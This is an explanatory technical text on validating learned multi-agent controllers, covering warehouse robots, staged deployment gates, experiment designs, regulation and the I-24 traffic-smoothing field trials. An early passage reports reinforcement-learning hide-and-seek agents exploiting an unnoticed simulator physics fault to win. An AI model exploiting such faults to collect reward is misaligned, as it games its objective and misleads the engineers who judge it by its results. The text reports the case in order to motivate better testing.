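Errors can grow as they spread from one robot to the next. Suppose robots drive in a line at 1.5 metres per second, and each one slows down 10% more than the robot ahead. If the leader slows by 0.1 metres per second, the tenth follower slows by 0.26 and the 29th stops. A test with ten robots would show only a small slowdown.

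### What hide-and-seek agents found in their simulator

A simulator can also contain faults in its physics that nobody notices until training rewards agents for using them. The best-known example comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), in which OpenAI researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place.

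After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million episodes later the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. The researchers expected no new strategies after this, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The simulator let agents move themselves even when they were not touching the ground, so a seeker could grip the box under it and move the box too. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes as well.

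An engineer who had approved the agents after 110 million episodes would have seen no sign of this, although the fault was there from the start. Retraining can therefore turn a harmless simulator fault into a serious one. Rewards were a poor warning because each team's score also depended on how well its opponents played. Watching the agents, or counting how often they moved and locked objects, was more informative. Another safeguard, used by Zhao and colleagues, is to test the policies in a second simulator with different physics code, which is less likely to contain the same fault.

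### Fitting the simulator and randomising it

System identification means measuring the real system and adjusting the simulator's parameters, such as friction, mass and delay, until the simulator matches the measurements. Several sets of parameter values may fit the same measurement. Suppose a robot driving at 1 metre per second takes 0.75 metres to stop. It may react after 0.25 seconds and brake at 1 metre per second squared, or react after 0.5 seconds and brake at 2. At 2 metres per second, the robot would take 2.5 metres to stop in the first case and 2 metres in the second. The engineer therefore has to measure at every speed the robots will use.

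Adjusting parameters does not help with effects the simulator lacks. Aljalbout and colleagues cite wear and the drop in battery voltage under load and with age. A simulator that fits new robots may not fit the same robots a year later. Developers can train a model on real data to correct the simulator's predictions, but the correction is unreliable in situations the data do not cover.

Domain randomisation trains the policy in many versions of the simulator because the real system's exact parameter values are unknown. The parameters for each version are chosen at random from wide ranges, in the hope that these include the real values. The policy gets no practice with values outside the ranges or with effects that every version omits. If the ranges are too wide, the policy may become too cautious to do its job.

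Zhao and colleagues add that randomisation gets harder with more agents because the relations between agents also need to vary. Ten robots, for example, have 90 one-way radio links. If the simulator chooses each link's delay independently, it will almost never make all 90 slow at once, as an overloaded network does. The simulator therefore also has to vary shared causes of delay, such as network load.

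In the tests, randomisation meant replacing 30% of actions with "stop". The comparison method records the states the trained team reaches in the realistic simulator, then retrains the team from those states.

| Training | Success in the training simulator | Success in the realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.9% | 14 of 30 |
| With randomisation | 90.0% | 15 of 30 |
| With recorded starting states | 98.5% | 20 of 30 |
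| With both | 99.4% | 23 of 30 |

One extra success is no evidence that randomisation helped on its own. The combined method did clearly better, but its extra training states and its test both came from the realistic simulator, so the result does not show how well the team would do with real robots.

### The six stages

Suppose a warehouse operator wants to replace the hand-written traffic rules for its 500 robots with a trained joint policy. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real computers and radios run the policy while a simulator stands in for the rest of the system. A scaled testbed uses a few small robots on a small floor. In shadow operation, the policy receives live data and proposes actions, but the old rules still control the robots.

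| Stage | Question | Measure | Pass criterion | Stop rule | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Does the team meet its specification? | Failure rate, and failures found by searching | Upper confidence bound below the limit | A search finds a plausible serious failure | Retrain the team |
| Varied simulation | Does it still do so when friction, delays and partners vary? | Failure rate in each setting | Limit met in every realistic setting | One realistic setting breaks the limit | Retrain, or restrict where the team may operate |
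| Hardware in the loop or scaled testbed | Do the real parts behave as simulated? | Message delay, missed deadlines, position errors | All values within the simulated ranges | A value outside the ranges | Correct the simulator and repeat the earlier stages |
| Shadow operation | Are the proposed actions sensible on live data? | Share of proposals that the guard would block | Share below a set limit in every area and shift | An unsafe proposal that nobody can explain | Disconnect the policy |
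| Small supervised trial | Can the team control real robots? | Hard braking and human interventions | Upper confidence bound below the limit | Any contact, or too many interventions | Stop the robots and restore the old rules |
| Gradual expansion | Does performance hold as the fleet grows? | Failures and delays across the whole site | Limits met at each fleet size | A limit broken, or a spreading traffic jam | Return to the last fleet size that passed |

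The developer should set each stage's criteria before it begins, because it is tempting to explain away a failure afterwards. The old rules must also stay installed and tested so that the developer can return to them. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend starting with slow, gentle movements, which are less sensitive to errors in the simulator. The results then apply only to those speeds, so raising the speed limit needs its own gate.

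Hardware tests also show how far to trust the simulator. An engineer can record a real run, replay the same actions in simulation and calculate the average squared difference between the two sequences of states:

E = (1/T) Σₜ ‖s_sim,t − s_real,t‖².

A large error indicates a large reality gap, but the measure covers only the kinds of situation in the recording.

Another measure is the correlation between several policies' success rates in simulation and on real robots. A value near 1 means that the policies that do better in simulation also do better in reality, but the rates themselves can still differ widely. If five policies succeed 99%, 98%, 97%, 96% and 95% of the time in simulation and 59%, 58%, 57%, 56% and 55% of the time in reality, the correlation is exactly 1 and the performance gap is 40 percentage points. A safety gate therefore needs to check the success rates as well as the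 correlation.

### One gate with numbers

Suppose ten robots begin the supervised trial in a closed aisle. They clear each batch of orders in five minutes. A batch fails if the guard has to brake a robot hard or the supervisor steps in. At most 1% of batches may fail.

The developer plans 1,000 trials, which take about 83 hours, and passes the team if no more than four fail.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
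|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.5% | 44% |
| 0.2% | 95% |

Even a team whose failure rate is half the limit will probably fail the stage, so the developer should start only if simulation predicts a much lower rate, or should plan more trials. The fifth failure ends the stage, because the team can no longer pass after that. Stopping at that point does not distort the result, but stopping as soon as the results look good would. Any contact with a person or another robot also ends the stage, however few failures there have been.

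If the team fails, the system returns to the old rules and the developer recreates the failures in simulation. The repaired team repeats the earlier stages and then runs 1,000 new trials. The old trials don't count toward the 1,000 because they tested a different policy.

Passing the trial is weak evidence about rare accidents. Even 1,000 trials without contact show only that the contact rate is below about 0.3%, so showing that the system meets a limit of one in a million still depends on simulation, proofs and the guard. The developer should therefore also compare the trial results with the simulator's prediction. Suppose the simulator predicted one failure in 10,000 trials and four of the 1,000 fail. The team passes, but if the prediction were right, a set of 1,000 trials would have four or more failures only about four times in a million. The developer should fix the simulator before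 enlarging the fleet, because the predictions for larger fleets come from it.

### Why ordinary staging misleads with many agents

Shadow operation cannot show how other agents would react to the new policy's actions. Suppose the old rules make robot A wait at a doorway while the new policy proposes "go". The recording shows robot B driving through because A waited, but not what B would have done if A had moved. Shadow operation can therefore test single decisions but not whole runs.

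Shadow operation also poses a problem for policies with memory, because their hidden state follows a history that the old rules produced, including waits and routes the new policy would not have chosen. The policy may behave differently once it controls the system and its memory reflects its own actions.

**Mixed fleets.** In an ordinary A/B test, the operator gives the new policy to randomly chosen robots and compares them with the rest. This works when one robot's policy does not affect another's results. Suppose two robots with the old policy take turns when they meet at a crossing, so each loses 2 seconds on average. A robot with the new policy pushes ahead of one with the old policy, so the new one loses no time and the old one loses 4 seconds. Two robots with the new policy block each other, and each loses 6 seconds.

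| Share of new robots | Average delay of new robots | Average delay of old robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 seconds |
| 10% | 0.6 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 50% | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| All | 6 seconds | – |

When 10% of the robots run the new policy, it appears to cut delays by almost three quarters. When half the fleet runs it, it appears to make no difference, and when every robot runs it, delays triple. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes a similar failure on online platforms. If a random half of all viewers get a new feature, every creator has a similar mix of viewers, so comparing creators would show no effect even if the feature had one.

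In a **cluster design**, the operator gives the new policy to every robot in some warehouses and to none in others. Each robot then interacts only with robots running the same policy, as it would after a full release. The comparison needs several similar warehouses, and it is still biased if a slow warehouse sends its orders to a fast one.

**Switchback designs** need only one building. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) defines them as designs that switch the entire system between the new and old versions over successive blocks of time. The main difficulty is carry-over. For example, a jam that the new policy causes in the evening may still slow down the old one the next morning. If carry-over lasts at most a known number of periods, the analysis can exclude outcomes whose recent history mixes the two versions. The operator also has to make each switch safe, for example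 by stopping all the robots first.

Both designs produce far fewer independent results than jobs, a problem that *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) treats as central. The 500 robots do 700,000 jobs in two weeks, but switching once a day gives only 14 blocks. A four-day test with two days for each policy has six possible orders. Even if the two policies were equally good, the new one would get the two best days by chance one time in six. Two weeks of testing can reveal a large difference in delay, but not a difference in rare collisions.

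The best design depends on how quickly people and robots adapt. The marketplace study advises against switchbacks when effects take days to appear and continue after the switch. The same problem would arise if workers were slow to learn how the new robots drive, so comparing separate buildings would work better.

**Larger fleets.** A fleet can work well up to a certain size and then fail abruptly. Suppose a doorway lets one robot through every 5 seconds, and each robot needs it 12 times an hour. If the robots arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives these average waits:

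| Robots | Share of the doorway's capacity | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 0.5 seconds |
| 40 | 67% | 5 seconds |
| 50 | 83% | 12.5 seconds |
| 58 | 97% | 72.5 seconds |
| 60 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

A trial with ten robots gives almost no warning of this, and going from 50 to 58 robots does more harm than adding the first 50. Team size can also change what agents do. In hide-and-seek, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more, because they could divide the work.

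The developer should therefore expand the fleet in small steps and predict the delays and failures at each new size before trying it. A wrong prediction is a reason to stop, even if the fleet is still within its limits. Expanding safely will become a bigger problem in road traffic as fleets grow. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, and CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an International Energy Agency forecast of 700,000 to three million robotaxis by 2035.

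### What retraining does to earlier evidence

In machine learning, a model's behaviour depends on its training data and learning process, and EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that such systems may be sensitive to model updates. A small change to the training can alter decisions that the developer did not mean to touch. In a team, it also changes the situations that the other agents meet. How much of the earlier evidence survives depends on what that evidence was about:

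| Evidence | After the developer retrains one agent |
|---|---|
| Proof about another agent's network alone | Still valid |
| Proof about the old version of the retrained network | No longer applies |
| Failure rate or Markov chain for the whole team | No longer applies, even to the agents that did not change |
| Contract between agents | Still valid if the new network meets the same contract |
| Guard that works for any policy | Still valid if the robots, partners and environment still fit its model |
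| Known failures | Useful as repeat tests, but passing them does not rule out new failures |
| Field trial | Applies to the old team, but still shows how well the simulator matches the hardware |

Contracts and guards are therefore especially useful for teams that change often. Keeping the old networks, data, simulator and settings under version control also matters, because the operator can return to an earlier team only by restoring all the parts that passed verification together.

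The gates limit how often a developer can release updates. If the supervised trial takes two weeks and a new version appears every week, no version will finish the trial before its successor arrives. Gradual releases also put several versions on the floor at once. Five versions have 15 pairings, counting each version with itself, and testing each version only with itself covers just five. It is simpler to update a whole building at once, after testing in a separate building.

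### What regulators ask for

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle regulations forum of UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules require manufacturers to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

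The evidence should come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An approval authority or another assessor reviews the safety case, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the vehicles after release. Under a proposed explanation of the rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the assessor could run confirmatory tests in simulation if those tests stay within what the simulator can handle.

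The rules do not set one numerical pass mark for every system. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they give less weight to fixed tests than to the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use. A developer therefore has to choose and defend thresholds like those in the gate above. The rules have two versions, one for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and one for signatories of a separate agreement, including the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, explains that each of those signatories must decide how much to adopt into its national rules.

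Since 2022, a special European Union scheme has allowed at most 1,500 registrations a year of each driverless vehicle type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) starts to lift this cap with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. The right-of-way tests involve the automated car and one other vehicle, so passing them would not show how fifty such cars behave when they share a ramp.

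In aviation, EASA asks for evidence in proportion to the risk. In a September 2026 paper, it suggests that authorities ask whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the operator will detect declining performance or unexpected behaviour after release. Its guidance on reinforcement learning is still a draft. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a concept paper that adds reinforcement learning to its earlier guidance and considers systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

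## What field tests of learned multi-agent control have shown

In November 2022, researchers put 100 cars with experimental cruise control into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Of these, 97 used a neural network controller trained by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes the experiment as the largest test, up to 2023, of automated vehicles designed to smooth traffic.

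The cars were meant to weaken stop-and-go waves. In dense traffic, braking grows from car to car, as in the line of robots described earlier, until cars further back stop for no visible reason and burn extra fuel speeding up again. A car that leaves a larger gap and holds a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave, which also helps the drivers behind it. In an earlier experiment with 21 human drivers on a circular road, one car with a hand-written controller cut fuel consumption by 20% to 40%. Highway drivers can change lanes, so nobody knew whether the same effect would occur there.

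### A simulator built from recorded drives

In *From Sim to Real*, Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues (2024) describe the simulator and a first road test with four cars. They drove an instrumented car along 14.5 kilometres of I-24 and recorded its speed. The westbound recordings, which contain most of the stop-and-go traffic, total 60 drives and 8.8 hours.

The simulator has a single lane. The lead car replays a recorded drive, the car with the learned policy follows it, and 5 to 25 simulated human drivers follow that car. These drivers obey a standard car-following formula, with parameters that make traffic waves grow at speeds below 18 metres per second. The policy therefore has to learn to damp the waves, because the simulated drivers don't do so themselves.

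Replaying real drives gives realistic traffic waves without a model of the whole highway. But the simulator used for training had no lane changes. The policy smooths traffic by leaving larger gaps, which encourage other drivers to cut in, so the simulator omitted the reaction most likely to spoil the result. Jang and colleagues later added a lane-changing model to test how well their controllers worked when cars changed lanes.

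Training was single-agent. The policy sees its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and chooses an acceleration. Its reward at each step is

r = 1 − c₀E − c₁a² − c₂P,

where E is the rate of fuel use, a is the acceleration, and P is 1 if the gap is too small or too large and 0 otherwise. Without P, the policy could save the most fuel by stopping on the highway. Each training episode lasts 100 seconds, much less than a drive along the test route, and the researchers warn that the policy may therefore be suboptimal on longer drives.

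*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained a related controller on even less data. It used only four recorded drives with clear traffic waves, because drives in free-flowing traffic slowed learning, and tested the controller on six others.

The Nashville researchers had also tried multi-agent training, in a detailed simulation of part of the I-210 freeway in California. When 10% of the simulated cars ran the learned policy, average fuel use fell by 25%. They judged a simulation of that kind too complex and slow for I-24, so they trained the I-24 policy without other copies of it in the traffic, although many copies would share the road when it was deployed.

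### The guard around the network

The first policy behaved badly when the car ahead was far away, slowly braking at high speed if the gap exceeded 150 metres. It had learned to stay within 120 metres, so the later stages of training contained no larger gaps. Such gaps do occur on the road, and the radar also reports 250 metres whenever it fails to detect the car ahead, for example in a sharp curve.

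Lichtlé and colleagues repaired this by mixing the policy's output π with a fixed acceleration of 0.75 metres per second squared:

a = (1 − c)π + 0.75c, with c = 1/(1 + e^(−(h − 120)/10)).

Here h is the gap in metres. The policy has 88% of the weight at 100 metres, half at 120 and 5% at 150. After the repair, a car could keep accelerating until it drove far too fast, so the researchers capped the speed at 35 metres per second and added a rule that brakes the car if it would reach a stopped car ahead in less than 6.5 seconds. When they later replayed the test drives in simulation, the learned car's accelerations had a visible peak at exactly 0.75, so the override was in regular use.

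A second layer was FollowerStopper, the hand-written controller from the circular road, which the researchers tuned to intervene less often than the original. It used the policy's speed when the gap to the vehicle ahead was large, blended it with that vehicle's speed as the gap shrank, and commanded a stop when the gap was very small. The last layer was the human driver, who was told to switch the controller off if in any doubt.

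These layers do the job of a shield, but without a proof that some safe action always remains. Lichtlé and colleagues say themselves that safety is difficult to guarantee fully in real conditions. They call their next step "software verification", although it consists of simulated tests. In Gazebo, a robotics simulator with different vehicle dynamics, the policy had to follow a car that accelerated steadily, oscillated, or stopped and started abruptly. Three tests with a real car came next:

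1. The car followed a simulated leader, so a serious mistake would end in a virtual collision.
2. A passenger read out the policy's chosen speed, and the driver followed it unless it seemed unsafe.
3. The policy controlled the car on a fast road with little traffic.

An engineer could probably have formally verified the network's individual decisions, for instance by checking whether it ever makes the car accelerate when close behind a slower one. The network has three inputs, fewer than the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that current verifiers can check in seconds. Lichtlé and colleagues kept the number of inputs small partly because a larger input space would be harder to verify.

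### Four cars in real traffic

On 6 August 2021, the policy controlled four Toyota RAV4s in three morning runs. Two human-driven cars went first to sample traffic that the policy's cars had not smoothed. Behind them, the policy's cars alternated with human-driven ones. Police helped all eleven cars enter the highway together, but other drivers soon cut in.

The learned cars' speeds closely matched the simulator's predictions for the same drives. The gaps between cars matched fairly well, with most of the differences around lane changes. This is good evidence about how the cars respond to the policy. The evidence about fuel is weaker because the researchers could not measure savings on the highway. Instead, they replayed the test drives in simulation and compared the learned car with a simulated human driver. The learned car's fuel efficiency was 8% better, with small gains for the cars behind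 it. In earlier simulations of congested traffic, the policy had cut fuel use by 16% for the learned car and by 10% on average for the platoon.

There was little congestion that day, which may explain part of the difference. The replay also assumes that other drivers would have changed lanes at the same moments behind either controller. Lichtlé and colleagues conclude that firm figures for energy savings will require tests on more days.

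### From four cars to a hundred

The 100-car test used a different policy. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* that most of the cars were Nissan Rogues, which would not accept acceleration commands from outside, so an added computer imitated presses of the cruise-control buttons on the steering wheel. The policy could choose only a maximum speed and a following gap of roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds. The manufacturer's cruise control did the rest, including the braking.

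The new policy also no longer received the distance to the car ahead, only whether its own car's sensors detected one. A central server, the Speed Planner, sent it a target speed based on reports from the fleet and commercial traffic data. The commercial data were about three minutes old, long enough for a car at 40 miles per hour to travel two miles, so the planner had to estimate current traffic conditions.

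The new policy had different inputs and outputs and ran mostly on a different car model, so the four-car runs gave little evidence of how it would behave. They did support the use of the simulator in which it trained.

A rule limited the speed settings that the policy could request. It first restricted the setting to between 15 miles per hour below and 5 above the car's average speed over the last second, and then to between 20 and 73. A car travelling at 50 could get any setting from 35 to 55. In a jam moving at 10, the first limit allowed at most 15, but the second raised the setting to 20. This was acceptable only because the setting is a maximum, and the manufacturer's system still kept its distance from the car ahead.

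The researchers used simulations to choose the controller from two versions of the Speed Planner and 12 vehicle controllers. They simulated a stop-and-go wave, a bottleneck and free-flowing traffic, with one car in 25 running the controller. The table shows how the deployed controller changed the results for all traffic, compared with human drivers alone. It gives a range where the two planners produced different results.

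| Scenario | Fuel per mile | Average speed | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go wave | −17% to −23% | −2% | +2% to +3% |
| Bottleneck | −3% | +9% | +15% |
| Free flow | No real change | No real change | +1% to +2% |

Fuel use alone would have been a bad criterion for judging controllers. One candidate, trained for low speeds, cut fuel use in free-flowing traffic by 25% to 29%, but did so by slowing it from 72 miles per hour to between 47 and 52. The team combined it with a second controller for high speeds, which left free-flowing traffic almost unchanged.

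The savings in the table are also uncertain. Jang and colleagues used one recorded drive for the congested scenario and one for the bottleneck, so the figures do not show how much the savings vary from one wave to another. They also used these scenarios to choose the controller, which tends to overstate the chosen controller's performance.

Some problems of scale were easier to foresee. The team first planned to send all 100 cars around a single loop, but cars leaving at the same exit could have queued back onto the highway, so it split the fleet between two routes. It also hired more than 150 drivers, checked each car's equipment before it left the car park, and made the system fall back to ordinary cruise control off the highway.

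### What the 100-car test measured

The test ran from 14 to 18 November, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*. The route included I-24 MOTION, a section of about four miles where 276 cameras track every vehicle. Lee and colleagues used this tracking data to map fuel consumption by time and place. The fuel figures are model estimates based on each vehicle's speed and acceleration and the slope of the road.

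The learned controllers were active 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% on 17 November. The share rose because drivers had grown more comfortable with the system and communication had become more reliable. If the fleet made up 4% of traffic, as in the simulations, actively controlled cars made up about 1.5% of traffic on the first day and 3.1% on the second.

Lee and colleagues did not expect so few cars to remove the waves, and the maps show that they did not. The paper gives no overall fuel saving. Its evidence that the cars helped consists of examples:

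- At about 8:25 on the first day, fuel use was very high along 1.5 kilometres of road where all the fleet's controllers were off. The second day had no such cluster of inactive cars and no similarly large area of high fuel use.
- At about 7:00 on the first day, a wave weakened as two active cars met it, grew while four inactive cars passed through, and weakened again when more active cars arrived.

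The first example is weak. Most of that stretch is uphill, where cars use more fuel anyway, and traffic differs from one day to the next. Drivers may also have switched the controllers off because traffic was already bad.

The second example is better because it follows a single wave, so differences between days cannot explain the result. But it is only one wave, and the researchers picked it after seeing the map. A stronger test would have switched the whole fleet on and off at random times, as in the switchback designs described earlier, and compared many waves.

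A test of a hand-written controller during the same week provided more direct evidence. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary et al., 2023) reports that one car using this controller, in one of the highway's four lanes, reduced both the swings in speed over time and the speed differences between vehicles. This suggests that a single car can smooth real traffic, but it does not show that a learned policy does so better than a few explicit rules.

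*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses data from the same cameras to study how much smoothing these waves could reduce emissions. The data cover nine weeks of weekday rush hours and more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories. The study does not measure the effect of the 2022 fleet. Recordings on this scale could also show how much fuel use varies between ordinary days, which an analyst has to know before attributing a difference between two days to the fleet.

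The test was even less informative about crashes. The fleet drove 22,752 miles in five days. Even with no crashes, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on its crash rate at about one per 7,600 miles, far above the human rate of three per million miles in Michigan's records. To show that the controlled cars were at least as safe as human drivers, the fleet would have needed to drive a million miles without a crash. That would take about 44 weeks at the same weekly mileage, and longer if only the miles with an active controller count.

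### Learned speed limits and traffic signals

A second learned system on I-24 controls electronic speed-limit signs instead of cars. Unlike the cruise controllers, it was trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) uses the camera data to assess how well the signs warn drivers of slow traffic ahead.

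That is a sensible measure for a warning system, and the cameras can supply far more data on it than on crashes. But a timely warning helps only if drivers slow down, so good warnings alone don't show that accidents have fallen. The cameras also cover only about four miles of the route, and traffic may differ at the signs elsewhere.

Speed-limit signs also need requirements that cover several signs together, because a sign showing 70 miles per hour just before one showing 30 makes drivers brake hard. A shield can prevent this by removing any speed limit that differs too much from the one on the neighbouring sign. This technique is also called invalid action masking, and *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) cites research on it. The rule is simple enough for an engineer to prove that it always leaves at least one permitted limit,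 whatever the networks output.

Learned traffic signals are an example of the scaled-testbed stage. Duckietown, which makes small robot cars for research, describes a miniature road network for signal controllers trained in simulation. Cameras detect the robot cars, an indoor positioning system records their true positions, and researchers can alter the sensor inputs or the road layout. They can therefore tell whether a bad decision came from the camera or from the policy, which is hard to do at a real junction. The robots do not behave like impatient drivers, so the testbed mainly checks sensing, timing and software. *Sim2Signal* (2026) provides benchmarks for the same step from simulation to reality.

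### What the trials relied on

| System | Learned agents in training | Real setting | Protection against bad decisions | Main evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 2021 | 1 | 4 cars on a highway | Hand-written speed controller and a driver | Test drives replayed in simulation |
| Cruise control, 2022 | 1 | 97 cars on a highway | Manufacturer's cruise control, limits on the setting and a driver | Camera records of particular waves |
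| Speed-limit signs | Several | Signs on a highway | Drivers, who still control their own cars | Quality of the warnings |
| Traffic signals | Varies | Miniature roads | No people on the road | Tests with robot cars |

In both cruise-control trials, the case for release was based on simulation, equipment checks and human supervision. The four-car policy was released without formal proof, and Lee and colleagues describe relying on the manufacturer's cruise control for safety in the larger test.

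The road test differed greatly from the simulations. The 2022 policy was trained with one controlled car, and the evaluation setup that Jang and colleagues illustrate has eight, each followed by 24 human drivers. The road test had 97 controlled cars, spaced less evenly, and four of them passed through the same wave close together. Several controlled cars in a row might smooth a wave better than one, or they might open several large gaps and attract more lane changes. Simulations with evenly spaced cars cannot show which would happen.

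Marzari and colleagues call the lack of rigorous guarantees a major barrier to using learned policies, and cite the four-car work as an example of growing interest in using them. The Nashville researchers deployed their network without such guarantees by giving it little authority and putting a person in every car. Few other teams can copy this; a warehouse with 500 robots, for example, would need 750 supervisors at the same ratio of drivers to cars.
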